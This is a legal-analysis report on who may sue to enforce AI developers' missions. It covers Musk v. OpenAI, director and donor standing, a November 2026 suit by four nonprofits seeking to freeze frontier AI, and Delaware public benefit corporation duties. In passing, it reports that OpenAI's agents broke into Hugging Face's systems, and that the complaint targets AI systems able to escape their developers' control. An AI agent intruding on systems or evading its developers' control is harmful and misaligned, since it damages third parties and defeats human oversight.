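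A donor who gives through an intermediary can still have standing to sue. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge in Musk's case held that he did not lose standing by giving $38 million that way. But using an intermediary gives the defendant an extra argument. If the intermediary is a donor-advised fund, its sponsor could avoid this by making the grant in trust under Delaware law and naming the donor as the person who may enforce it. Some sponsors would probably refuse, for fear that the donor would seem to have kept control of money already claimed as a tax deduction. Because money in a donor-advised fund cannot go back to the donor, a donor who wants a right to sue should settle the terms before contributing to it, or give directly to the nonprofit.

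## Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk was better placed to enforce OpenAI's mission than almost any other private person. He had co-founded the charity and was one of its largest early donors, and he had emails in which its leaders seemed to promise it would stay a nonprofit. He could also afford years of litigation. He lost because the court found he had sued too late, so no judge or jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

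### The 2024 filings

Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024. That suit was a contract case over OpenAI's founding aims as a nonprofit (Fortune, 2025). He withdrew it in June and filed a new suit in federal court on August 5, 2024.

In November he expanded the case to 26 claims. His AI company xAI joined as a plaintiff, as did Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had also worked for him. He added Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, as a defendant. Many of the claims concerned competition or false advertising, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later moved most of those to a second phase of the case.

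The claim closest to OpenAI's mission was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he gave money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source, and that OpenAI broke both terms by becoming a closed, for-profit business. He gave about $38 million, according to the January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Most of it came in quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. Another $12.7 million paid the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. An earlier ruling put the total above $44 million.

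### Each side's story

Musk had no gift agreement, so he relied on emails. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise more money, he told them to leave and start a company or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

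Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over during the case, were Musk's best evidence that these assurances were insincere. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a "b-corp" (a benefit corporation) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote of Musk that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, echoed this wording when he told the jury that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity".

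The notes also fit OpenAI's account that the founders had fought over who would control the organization. Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and worried that Musk's terms would remove the others' ability to choose. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding xAI, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

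OpenAI also argued that the donations had no conditions attached and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Microsoft argued that it knew of no conditions. Jurata, one of the defense lawyers, told The American Lawyer (2026) that nobody had mentioned any to Microsoft and that its extensive checks before investing had found none.

### The refusal of a preliminary injunction

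Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case went on. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that they will probably win. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on March 4, holding in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that Musk had not shown this.

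The judge called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. She found the emails "highly suggestive" and rejected OpenAI's argument that there was no evidence of any commitment to Musk. But there was also evidence that Musk had thought about turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

The rest of her reasoning favored Musk, provided that a trust existed. Protecting the trust would serve the public interest. An order keeping OpenAI as it was would not be unfair to Altman and Brockman, because they had promised at the start not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that the harm is irreparable when a nonprofit uses the public's money, in the form of donors' tax deductions, to turn itself into a for-profit. She offered a trial on this claim within the year. That prospect may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, which announced two months later that the nonprofit would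 keep control.

In February, Musk had offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets on behalf of a group of buyers. OpenAI pointed out that he was also asking the court to forbid any transfer of those assets, apparently with an exception for himself. Gonzalez Rogers said the offer undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

Musk and Zilis also asked for an order against self-dealing, to stop OpenAI from doing business with companies in which the defendants had a material financial interest. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this claim because neither plaintiff had standing. California's self-dealing statute allows suits by the attorney general, the charity, its current members, directors and officers, and relators. Musk had left the board in February 2018 and Zilis in March 2023, and the attorney general had not made either a relator. Zilis could have brought the claim while she was still a director.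 The statute does not let donors sue for self-dealing, even if they can sue over the charity's purpose.

The two requests based on competition law failed too. Musk and xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund rivals, but their main evidence was news articles, and xAI had meanwhile raised more than $11 billion. They also objected to people with ties to Microsoft sitting in on OpenAI's board, but those people had left before Musk raised the point in court.

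### Why the judge let Musk sue

OpenAI argued throughout the case that Musk had no right to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a footnote in March 2025. She explained why on January 15, 2026, when she denied OpenAI's request for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial.

Gonzalez Rogers relied mainly on the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the common law that courts often follow. The second edition, from 1959, said that settlors could not sue to enforce a charitable trust unless they had a special interest in it. The third edition lets them sue. OpenAI argued that California had adopted only the older rule, which the state's Supreme Court relied on in *Holt*. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California courts regularly look to the third edition for guidance, and that one had already let a donor sue UCLA in *L.B. Research*.

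This is a reasonable prediction of what California's courts would do, but it is not settled law. The California cases she cited for using the third edition did not decide whether a settlor can sue, and the plaintiff lost in one of them, the Narcotics Anonymous case. She also treated Musk as a settlor before anyone had decided whether there was a trust. That helped him get to trial, where he would still have had to prove that a trust existed.

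She gave two further grounds. The first was that Musk had a special interest, meaning a stake in the charity different enough from the general public's that a court will let the person who has it sue. This ground adds little, because the third edition treats every settlor as having one.

The other ground was section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which could help many more people sue. OpenAI argued that the section did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation. Gonzalez Rogers relied on *Lidow*, as the 2025 petitioners had, and held that the section applied because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, kept its headquarters, and allegedly breached its duties in California. If other courts agree, the OpenAI Foundation's officers could also use the section, despite *Wier*.

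### Gifts through intermediaries

Most of Musk's donations reached OpenAI through intermediaries. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His agreements with Vanguard and Fidelity warned that he would no longer control the money. OpenAI argued that he therefore had no personal stake in the money and lacked standing under Article III.

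OpenAI relied on *Pinkert*, the case about the fees on a donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers found three differences:

1. Pinkert sued the sponsor of his fund. Musk was suing the charity that finally received the money.
2. Pinkert had never had a right to say how the sponsor should pay its fees. Musk did have a right to advise where his money should go, and he had used it to send the money to OpenAI.
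3. The trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished that case from one in which a donor attaches a restriction to a gift and sues to enforce it, which is what Musk claimed to be doing.

She added that the opposite rule would significantly reduce the enforcement of many charitable trusts.

The ruling is open to attack because Vanguard and Fidelity owned the money when it went to OpenAI and were free to ignore Musk's advice. A court could therefore decide that they were the settlors and that any conditions Musk set were not theirs. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the fact that the sponsors had always done what Musk asked. A donor would be in a safer position if the fund sent the charity a letter repeating the donor's conditions.

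### Did the $38 million create a trust?

The court never decided whether Musk's donations created a trust. Under the Restatement, a gift for a charity's "general purposes" does not create a trust, but a gift to a hospital for medical research does. OpenAI said Musk's money was an ordinary gift in support of its mission.

Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor's purpose can be specific enough to create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does. For example, a gift to a research hospital creates a trust if it is limited to medical research. Musk could likewise have given money on the condition that OpenAI remain nonprofit and open-source. Whether he had attached that condition was a disputed fact, so it had to go to trial.

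This is generous to donors, because nearly everyone who gives to a nonprofit expects it to remain one. Under her approach, a donor would still have to prove that they had made this a term of the gift. Musk sent his clearest email in September 2017, after he had paid most of the money, so it is weak evidence of the terms of those earlier gifts and better evidence of the terms of his later rent payments. He also argued that founders should be exempt from the rule about general-purpose gifts. Gonzalez Rogers called that argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not rule on it.

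Musk's other claims against OpenAI also survived. They were fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of trust that misleads someone, even without intent to deceive) and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense).

The only claim left against Microsoft was for aiding and abetting. Musk had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of a breach, and he had a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". A jury could have read the email as evidence that Microsoft knew of a breach or as idle curiosity.

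### The trial

The trial opened in Oakland on April 28, 2026, before a nine-member jury. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* explains that Gonzalez Rogers split the trial in two, with remedies to follow only if she found the defendants liable. The advisory jury would recommend an answer on liability, but she would make the decision.

By then, Musk wanted Altman removed and OpenAI returned to nonprofit form. He also wanted between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). Musk was the first witness. Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him as saying that he gave "$38 million of essentially free funding" and that OpenAI used it to build an $800 billion company.

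Three claims, no longer including fraud, went to the jury. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* lists them as breach of charitable trust against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation, unjust enrichment against those three and OpenAI Group PBC, and aiding and abetting against Microsoft.

OpenAI had several defenses besides the filing deadline. One was laches, which bars a claim if the plaintiff's unreasonable delay harmed the defendant, even if no fixed deadline has passed. Another was "unclean hands", the principle that a court may refuse to help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. OpenAI based this defense on Musk's efforts to hire its employees for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

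On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had filed too late. The jurors answered yes to the first and third of the verdict form's eight questions, which were whether the deadline had passed for the trust claim and for the unjust enrichment claim. The form's instructions were then to skip everything else, including the claim against Microsoft and the other defenses.

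Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as the court's own that day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). DW reported that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

### Why Musk was too late

Musk had three years to bring the trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, counted from when he discovered the wrong or had reason to discover it. He filed on August 5, 2024, so the trust claim was late if he knew or should have known of the breach before August 5, 2021. The cut-off for unjust enrichment was August 5, 2022. For the claim against Microsoft, devtake gives a cut-off of November 14, 2021, three years before Musk added Microsoft to the case.

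| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late 2017 | Musk suspects a swindle; Altman and Brockman tell him they want to keep the nonprofit |
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for a for-profit, OpenAI LP; Musk does not reply |
| March 2019 | Altman sends Musk a draft announcement, and OpenAI then makes OpenAI LP public |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and publicly complains that Microsoft has "essentially captured" OpenAI |
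| August 5, 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| August 5, 2024 | Musk files the federal suit |

Musk said he discovered the truth only in 2023, after the $10 billion deal. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that Altman and Brockman had reassured him whenever he grew suspicious. This was enough to get past summary judgment. Gonzalez Rogers held in January that Musk's suspicion in 2017 did not prove he knew he could not trust them, particularly since he kept paying OpenAI's rent for almost three more years.

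The jurors gave no reasons, but it is easy to see why the reassurances did not help Musk. The last clear promise in the record dates from January 2018, when Brockman told him that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. Such a promise can excuse a plaintiff for not investigating only while it is reasonable to believe it. Seven months after Brockman's promise, Musk had been emailed the terms of a for-profit. When OpenAI announced the company in March 2019, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI", so he knew that it existed.

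Musk had a better argument about what he was not told. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors understood they "should never expect a profit". But the for-profit could pay out more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share of the rest. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit, and there is no evidence that Altman told Musk about the transfer. Someone who knew only of a small fundraising subsidiary might reasonably have thought the charity was intact.

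But the California Supreme Court held in *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988) that the limitations period starts once a person suspects wrongdoing, even if they do not yet know the specific facts that would prove it. In September 2020, Musk tweeted that Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, seemed like "the opposite of open". The tweet was very damaging to his case because open source was one of the two terms he later claimed to have set, so he was complaining about the alleged breach itself almost four years before he filed.

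Musk's case had a built-in difficulty because the more clearly he had set his terms, the sooner he should have noticed that OpenAI was breaking them.

### The appeal

Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In late May, his lawyers were preparing that appeal and a possible second phase of the case on his antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). As of December 2026, there was no report of a Ninth Circuit ruling, and it was unclear whether Musk had formally appealed. The antitrust claims could delay his appeal, because a losing party in federal court usually cannot appeal until the judge has resolved every claim.

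An appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have discovered the breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. The advisory jury makes little formal difference. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that such a verdict technically has "no standing" with the higher court, which would review the judge's decision instead. Musk would do better to argue that the court made a legal error, such as applying the wrong limitation period.

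An appeal would also put the rulings that helped Musk at risk. OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing that he never had standing, and the Ninth Circuit must decide whether he had Article III standing even if neither side raises the issue. If it ruled against him on standing, other donors could lose the most favorable decision they have.

### What the result means for later plaintiffs

The verdict ends Musk's claims unless he wins on appeal. It does not bind the attorneys general or other donors, and it leaves open whether OpenAI's early donations created a trust, whether the for-profit breached it, and what remedy a court could order so many years later. The standing rulings remain, but a later plaintiff can cite them only as persuasive authority, because a federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind any other court.

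Other donors from OpenAI's early years would probably also be too late to challenge the 2019 move. They might not have received Altman's emails, but OpenAI announced the for-profit publicly and newspapers covered it. A donor who paid no attention would have to explain why they had no reason to look.

A new breach could start a new limitations period. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), a copy shop owner had known for years that a supplier was overcharging on its monthly bills. The Supreme Court of California let the owner sue over the recent bills because each one was a separate wrong. By the same reasoning, if the limitations period is three years, someone with standing could challenge OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization until October 2028. OpenAI would answer that the recapitalization only completed a change that began in 2019. That answer seems weak for the nonprofit's right to profits above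 the investors' cap, which the nonprofit did not give up until 2025.

California's attorney general has much longer to sue. Section 12596 of the state's Government Code allows ten years for actions over charitable assets, so the office could in principle challenge the 2019 transfers until 2029. In Delaware, the Court of Chancery applies laches, but for claims that directors breached their duties it usually applies a three-year statutory limit by analogy.

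These limitations periods work well for sudden losses, such as a treasurer emptying a charity's bank account, but poorly for gradual change. If Musk had sued in August 2018, he would have had only a draft term sheet to complain about, and OpenAI would have said that nothing had happened yet. In 2019, it could have said that the nonprofit still controlled the business, that investors' profits were capped and that the mission came first, all of which was true on paper. If the period began with the announcement in March 2019, it ended in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most people had any reason to care about its structure. Even if the period began in September 2020, Musk's first suit in early 2024 would have missed the deadline.

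A plaintiff can sometimes sue early by seeking only limited relief, such as a declaration. In 2019 Musk could have asked a court to declare whether OpenAI could move its technology into a company with outside investors, as the trustees in *Holt* sought a declaration. A state court would have been the better choice, because a federal court would have required him to show an imminent injury.

The other solution is to agree on the timing in advance. A plaintiff can ask the charity to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period while they negotiate. A donor can also define a breach as a specific event, such as the transfer of any AI model out of the nonprofit, and require written notice within 30 days, so that both sides know when the limitations period starts. The donor would still have to read the notice and be willing to sue over the first transfer, even if it looked harmless.

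## Directors, employees, beneficiaries and public-interest groups

Directors have the clearest private right to enforce a charity's mission, at least in California. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's self-dealing claim because he had left OpenAI's board in 2018. If he had still been a director, he could have brought it without proving that his donations created a trust. Employees, beneficiaries, rivals and campaign groups have much weaker legal grounds to sue.

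### Why a minority of directors can sue

In *Holt*, three of an osteopathic college's 26 trustees sued the other 23. The other trustees and the attorney general both argued that only the attorney general could bring such a case, but the Supreme Court of California disagreed. Justice Traynor reasoned that suits by trustees would not expose a charity to endless litigation, and that trustees are the people most likely to notice wrongdoing. The attorney general told the court that he had no information about whether the trustees were diverting assets, yet he had already decided not to sue.

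The majority also argued that a charitable corporation's board members are not really trustees, because the corporation owns the property. Traynor thought this made no difference, since the board alone controls the assets. The attorney general must be a party to a director's suit but cannot veto it.

Justice McComb dissented, writing that a majority of the board runs a corporation and that no California statute let a minority challenge the majority's decisions in court. The legislature later settled the point by including directors in section 5142's list of plaintiffs. Traynor cited a Delaware decision, *Cannon v. Stephens*, among the cases supporting his view, which may help directors of a Delaware charity like OpenAI's.

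### OpenAI's board in November 2023

This right is of little use if no director wants to exercise it. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner) dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to quit unless he returned, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Within five days the board had agreed to take him back. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors.

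The *Petition for Attorney General Action* says the board dismissed Altman because he had been dishonest about safety processes and had withheld important financial information. According to the petitioners, people with a profit motive then forced out the directors who cared about the mission. In March 2024, however, a law firm hired by the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. Employees had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, but they may also have preferred Altman as a boss.

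A lawsuit would probably not have saved the old board. The four directors were a majority and had already used their strongest power, and no judge could have ordered hundreds of people to keep working for OpenAI. The departure of McCauley, Sutskever and Toner mattered more in 2025, when the nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the investors' cap. They might have been willing to challenge that, but they had been off the board for almost two years. D'Angelo, the fourth director, could still have sued, but there is no sign that he wanted to.

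The Foundation directors most likely to sue today are probably Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, because neither sits on the PBC's board. If they sued, they might have to pay their own lawyers while the other directors defended themselves at the charity's expense. The majority might also try to vote them out, and a board that chooses its own members can easily lose its dissenters this way. The MOU requires the Foundation to have two directors who are not on the PBC's board, but they do not have to be these two.

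### Can a former director sue?

To sue as a director in California, a person must be on the board when the case is filed, but can continue it after leaving. In *Turner v. Victoria*, a director of a charitable foundation sued over a settlement with its late founder's disinherited son, and her colleagues then declined to re-elect her. The Supreme Court of California let her continue the case. Otherwise, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by removing the director who brought it from the board.

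Debra Turner was still a director when she filed, so McCauley and Toner would have had to sue before giving up their seats, during the few days they were negotiating over Altman's return. They also had no obvious grounds to sue at that point, because the board had not yet approved the changes that critics later challenged.

Delaware law is less certain. A stockholder who sues on a company's behalf there usually loses standing if they sell their shares before the case ends, and a court might treat a director who leaves the board the same way. Former directors can still give evidence, apply to become relators, or brief an attorney general, who may learn more from them than from anyone else outside the company.

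### The special interest doctrine

To sue, someone who has never sat on the board needs another connection to the charity. Traynor noted in *Holt* that most states also allow suits by a person with "a sufficient special interest", one the general public does not share.

Blasko, Crossley and Lloyd (1993), in *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector*, looked for patterns in the cases and found five factors that influenced judges:

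- how extraordinary the challenged act and the requested remedy are
- whether there is evidence of fraud or misconduct
- whether the attorney general is available and effective
- what kind of group the charity benefits, and how that group is related to the charity
- the particular facts of the case

The Edes Home was a charity in Washington, D.C., that housed poor, elderly widows. When its trustees planned to close the home and sell the building, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals let women from the group the charity served challenge the plan in *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990). The closure threatened the charity's basic purpose, so it was not an everyday management decision. The beneficiaries were also a small group whose membership a court could easily check.

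A member of the public might use the same doctrine to challenge OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. Giving up a charity's claim to most of the possible profits from AGI is at least as extraordinary as closing a home for widows. A complaint about a new ChatGPT feature would be much weaker. An order to restore what the charity gave up would also be easier to justify than damages for the plaintiff. The plaintiff could cite Brockman's private notes as evidence of bad faith, though no court has found that he or Altman did anything wrong.

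Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings reviewed OpenAI for more than a year, which would count against the plaintiff. Judges are more willing to let someone else sue when the attorney general has neglected a charity, often for lack of staff. The plaintiff could not argue that Bonta and Jennings ignored the problem, but could argue that they asked the wrong question, as the attorney general did in *Holt*.

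The claim would most likely fail because OpenAI's charity exists to benefit about eight billion people, so being one of them does not distinguish a plaintiff from the public. Some beneficiaries want AGI soon and others want it delayed, so no plaintiff could fairly represent the rest. A court that allowed one beneficiary to sue would also have no obvious reason to refuse any other.

Narrowing the group of plaintiffs does not help much. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the charity's purpose does not single them out. Hugging Face suffered a loss when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but that does not make it a special beneficiary of the charity. The doctrine would work better for a narrower promise. If the OpenAI Foundation set up a fund to train nurses at ten named rural clinics and then closed it, the clinics would be in much the same position as the widows. Their suit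 might save the fund, but it would not give them any say over AGI.

It is harder to predict how a court would rule on particular facts. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had a special interest, but only after treating him as a settlor, which most people could not claim to be. It is also unclear whether the doctrine applies to OpenAI at all, because Section 5142 does not list people with a special interest and *Wier* describes the Delaware attorney general's power as exclusive.

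### Employees and former employees

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, submitted a brief supporting Musk's case. They said that OpenAI's leaders had described the nonprofit's control as essential to the mission and had used it to recruit staff. They argued that removing that control would violate the mission.

They wrote as *amici curiae* (friends of the court), who can offer a judge facts and arguments but cannot demand documents, ask for a remedy or appeal. They did not appear to have a claim of their own, because working for a charity, like founding one, does not count as giving it property.

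Close ties to a charity do not by themselves give someone standing to sue. In 2006 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that alumni of the Milton Hershey School, a charitable boarding school, had no standing to challenge an agreement about how the school was run. But in *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court let workers challenge a plan to give away a foundation's assets because the foundation had been set up to help employees of certain companies. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, was never meant to benefit its staff in particular.

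Employees can sue over their own jobs. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects some employees of large AI developers from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks. If OpenAI fired a safety researcher for such a report, the researcher could sue and might uncover documents about how the company made the decision. The court could award lost pay or order the company to rehire the researcher, but it would have no reason to rule on the charity's purpose. Many employees also own shares in OpenAI's public benefit corporation, which may give them rights as stockholders.

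### Rival companies

Rivals can afford to sue and may have lost business to OpenAI. On December 12, 2024, Meta wrote to Bonta urging him to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit. Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if start-ups could have a nonprofit's tax status until they began making money, according to The Markup. Bonta's investigation had begun before the letter. Six days earlier, a deputy attorney general had asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer the charity's assets and what they were worth.

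Meta could not easily have taken the same complaint to court, because a company cannot enforce a charity's purpose just because it has lost business. A rival also gains from slowing OpenAI down, whether or not that helps the mission. OpenAI has accused Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of colluding to undermine it, and Bonta's office said it was reviewing a letter on the subject, as ArcaMax reported. A competitor would do better to sue over its own losses under antitrust or false advertising law, as xAI did.

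### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

Public Citizen has written repeatedly to the attorneys general about OpenAI since the board dispute. The group argued that if the nonprofit no longer served its purpose, it should dissolve and its value should go to another charity. In October 2024 Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, estimated that control of OpenAI was worth at least $30 billion. Public Citizen had no standing under charity law, so it could only ask the attorneys general to act.

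On November 12, 2026, it sued under a different law, along with three other nonprofits: the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They filed in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, and Tyler Whitmer, who signed Not For Private Gain's open letter.

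*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying AI more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing. It reports that they also want to stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the attack on Hugging Face and quotes the companies' own warnings. Anthropic, for example, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the groups suing call five practices unlawful, including developing AGI at all and deploying systems that can escape their developers'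 control. The groups also say the companies are creating a public nuisance.

Until 2004, anyone could sue on the public's behalf under California's unfair competition law. Voters then approved Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property", as quoted in Horvitz & Levy's *CMA's standing to sue health insurer under the UCL* (2026).

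*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms threatened by the companies' models. They cite this diversion instead of a fear that AI will destroy humanity, which is not a loss of money.

The best precedent for public-interest groups involves the health insurer Aetna, which threatened to drop doctors from its network for referring patients outside it. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, diverted staff time to oppose the policy and then sued. The state Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023). According to Severson's law firm summary, *California Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of California, Inc*, an organization has standing if it spends money responding to a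 practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Money spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count. Mellino, a lawyer at the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, points out that the organization does not need to have done business with the defendant.

Public Citizen has campaigned on corporate accountability since the 1970s, so it should have little trouble proving that its mission came first. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder to prove that it diverted resources, because the companies can argue that responding to AI risks is its ordinary work. Each group will need specific evidence, such as a project it postponed and the hours its staff spent on AI incidents instead.

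The groups would probably have failed in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against a policy it opposes.

The suit does not appear to rely on any company's mission. The groups make the same basic case against OpenAI and Anthropic as against Google and Meta, which have no comparable mission clause. The OpenAI Foundation is a defendant, but the complaint treats it and the PBC as one AI developer. The groups could win without the court deciding what OpenAI or Anthropic owes humanity under its certificate.

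A future plaintiff might try to enforce a mission through California's unfair competition law, which private plaintiffs can sometimes use to sue over breaches of laws they could not enforce directly. A campaign group that had lost money could argue that OpenAI's business depends on a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI would answer that section 5142 specifies who may sue over such a breach, and that California courts do not let plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to bring claims that another law clearly bars. This defense would probably succeed if the court read section 5142 as a complete list of who may sue.

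Even with standing, the groups will struggle to get the injunction they want, which would freeze advanced AI. Hetzscholdt finds much of their evidence about safety failures persuasive but thinks the injunction will be considerably harder to justify. California judges can also decline to use the unfair competition law to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether to freeze advanced AI is a very large one.

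State attorneys general can seek similar orders without proving they lost money. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's request was still pending in mid-November.

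The nonprofits' case is at a very early stage. No defendant had filed a response by November 13, and Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on November 18, mentions no ruling. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the first responses were probably not due until mid-December.

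## Public benefit corporations and the stockholders who may sue

Someone with no right to sue over a charity's purpose can still buy stock in a PBC, and Delaware lets a PBC's stockholders sue over the balancing duty if they own enough shares. OpenAI and Anthropic both do business through Delaware PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* sets out the rules in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law. Ordinary corporate law governs everything else about a PBC.

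### The stated benefit

A plaintiff would start with the company's certificate of incorporation, because section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit there. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on people or interests other than the stockholders. It can be artistic, religious, environmental, scientific or technological, among other things. A company could promise something as narrow as cleaning up rivers or as broad as advancing technology, which an AI developer would do anyway.

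Anthropic told investors that its stated benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI, with humanity's long-term good as the aim. A stockholder who thinks nobody should build advanced AI could not rely on this clause, since developing AI is part of the benefit. But if Anthropic released a model that had failed the company's own safety tests, a stockholder could argue that this was not "responsible" development.

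Unlike the purpose clause of a California charity, a PBC's stated benefit does not place a charitable trust on the company's assets. Anthropic can pay profits to its stockholders, and it can sell its technology without first showing that the sale serves humanity.

### The balancing duty

Section 365, which creates the balancing duty, does not rank profit, the people the company affects and the stated benefit, or give them weights.

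Suppose Anthropic's board is considering a model that would earn $10 billion a year but put many translators out of work, and the model's safety tests were inconclusive. The directors have to consider the earnings, the translators and humanity's long-term benefit. Releasing the model, delaying it, or releasing it with restrictions might each be a lawful balance, but the directors would break the law if they considered only the earnings.

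The duty also protects profit, so a stockholder could sue if the board delayed the model for years without considering the lost earnings.

Section 365 applies to directors, but officers and engineers make most decisions about how to train and test a model. A plaintiff would have to connect a failure in testing to something the board decided or ignored.

### Outsiders have no claim

The translators could not sue the directors for balancing interests badly. Under section 365, a PBC's directors owe no duty to a person just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI system could still sue the company for negligence, but that claim would not depend on the company being a PBC.

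Directors must therefore weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects, but only stockholders can sue if the directors fail to do so. The obvious reason for Delaware's legislators to set this limit is that if everyone affected by a PBC could sue its board, a PBC would face far more lawsuits than an ordinary company, and few founders would choose the form.

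### Protection for informed and disinterested decisions

Stockholders who do sue face a generous standard. A director's balancing decision satisfies the director's duties if it meets three conditions:

- The director was informed, meaning that they had considered the important facts reasonably available.
- The director was disinterested, meaning that they had no personal conflict of interest.
- The decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

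The last condition is very easy to meet. A plaintiff who shows that most sensible people would have delayed releasing the model still loses if a few would have released it.

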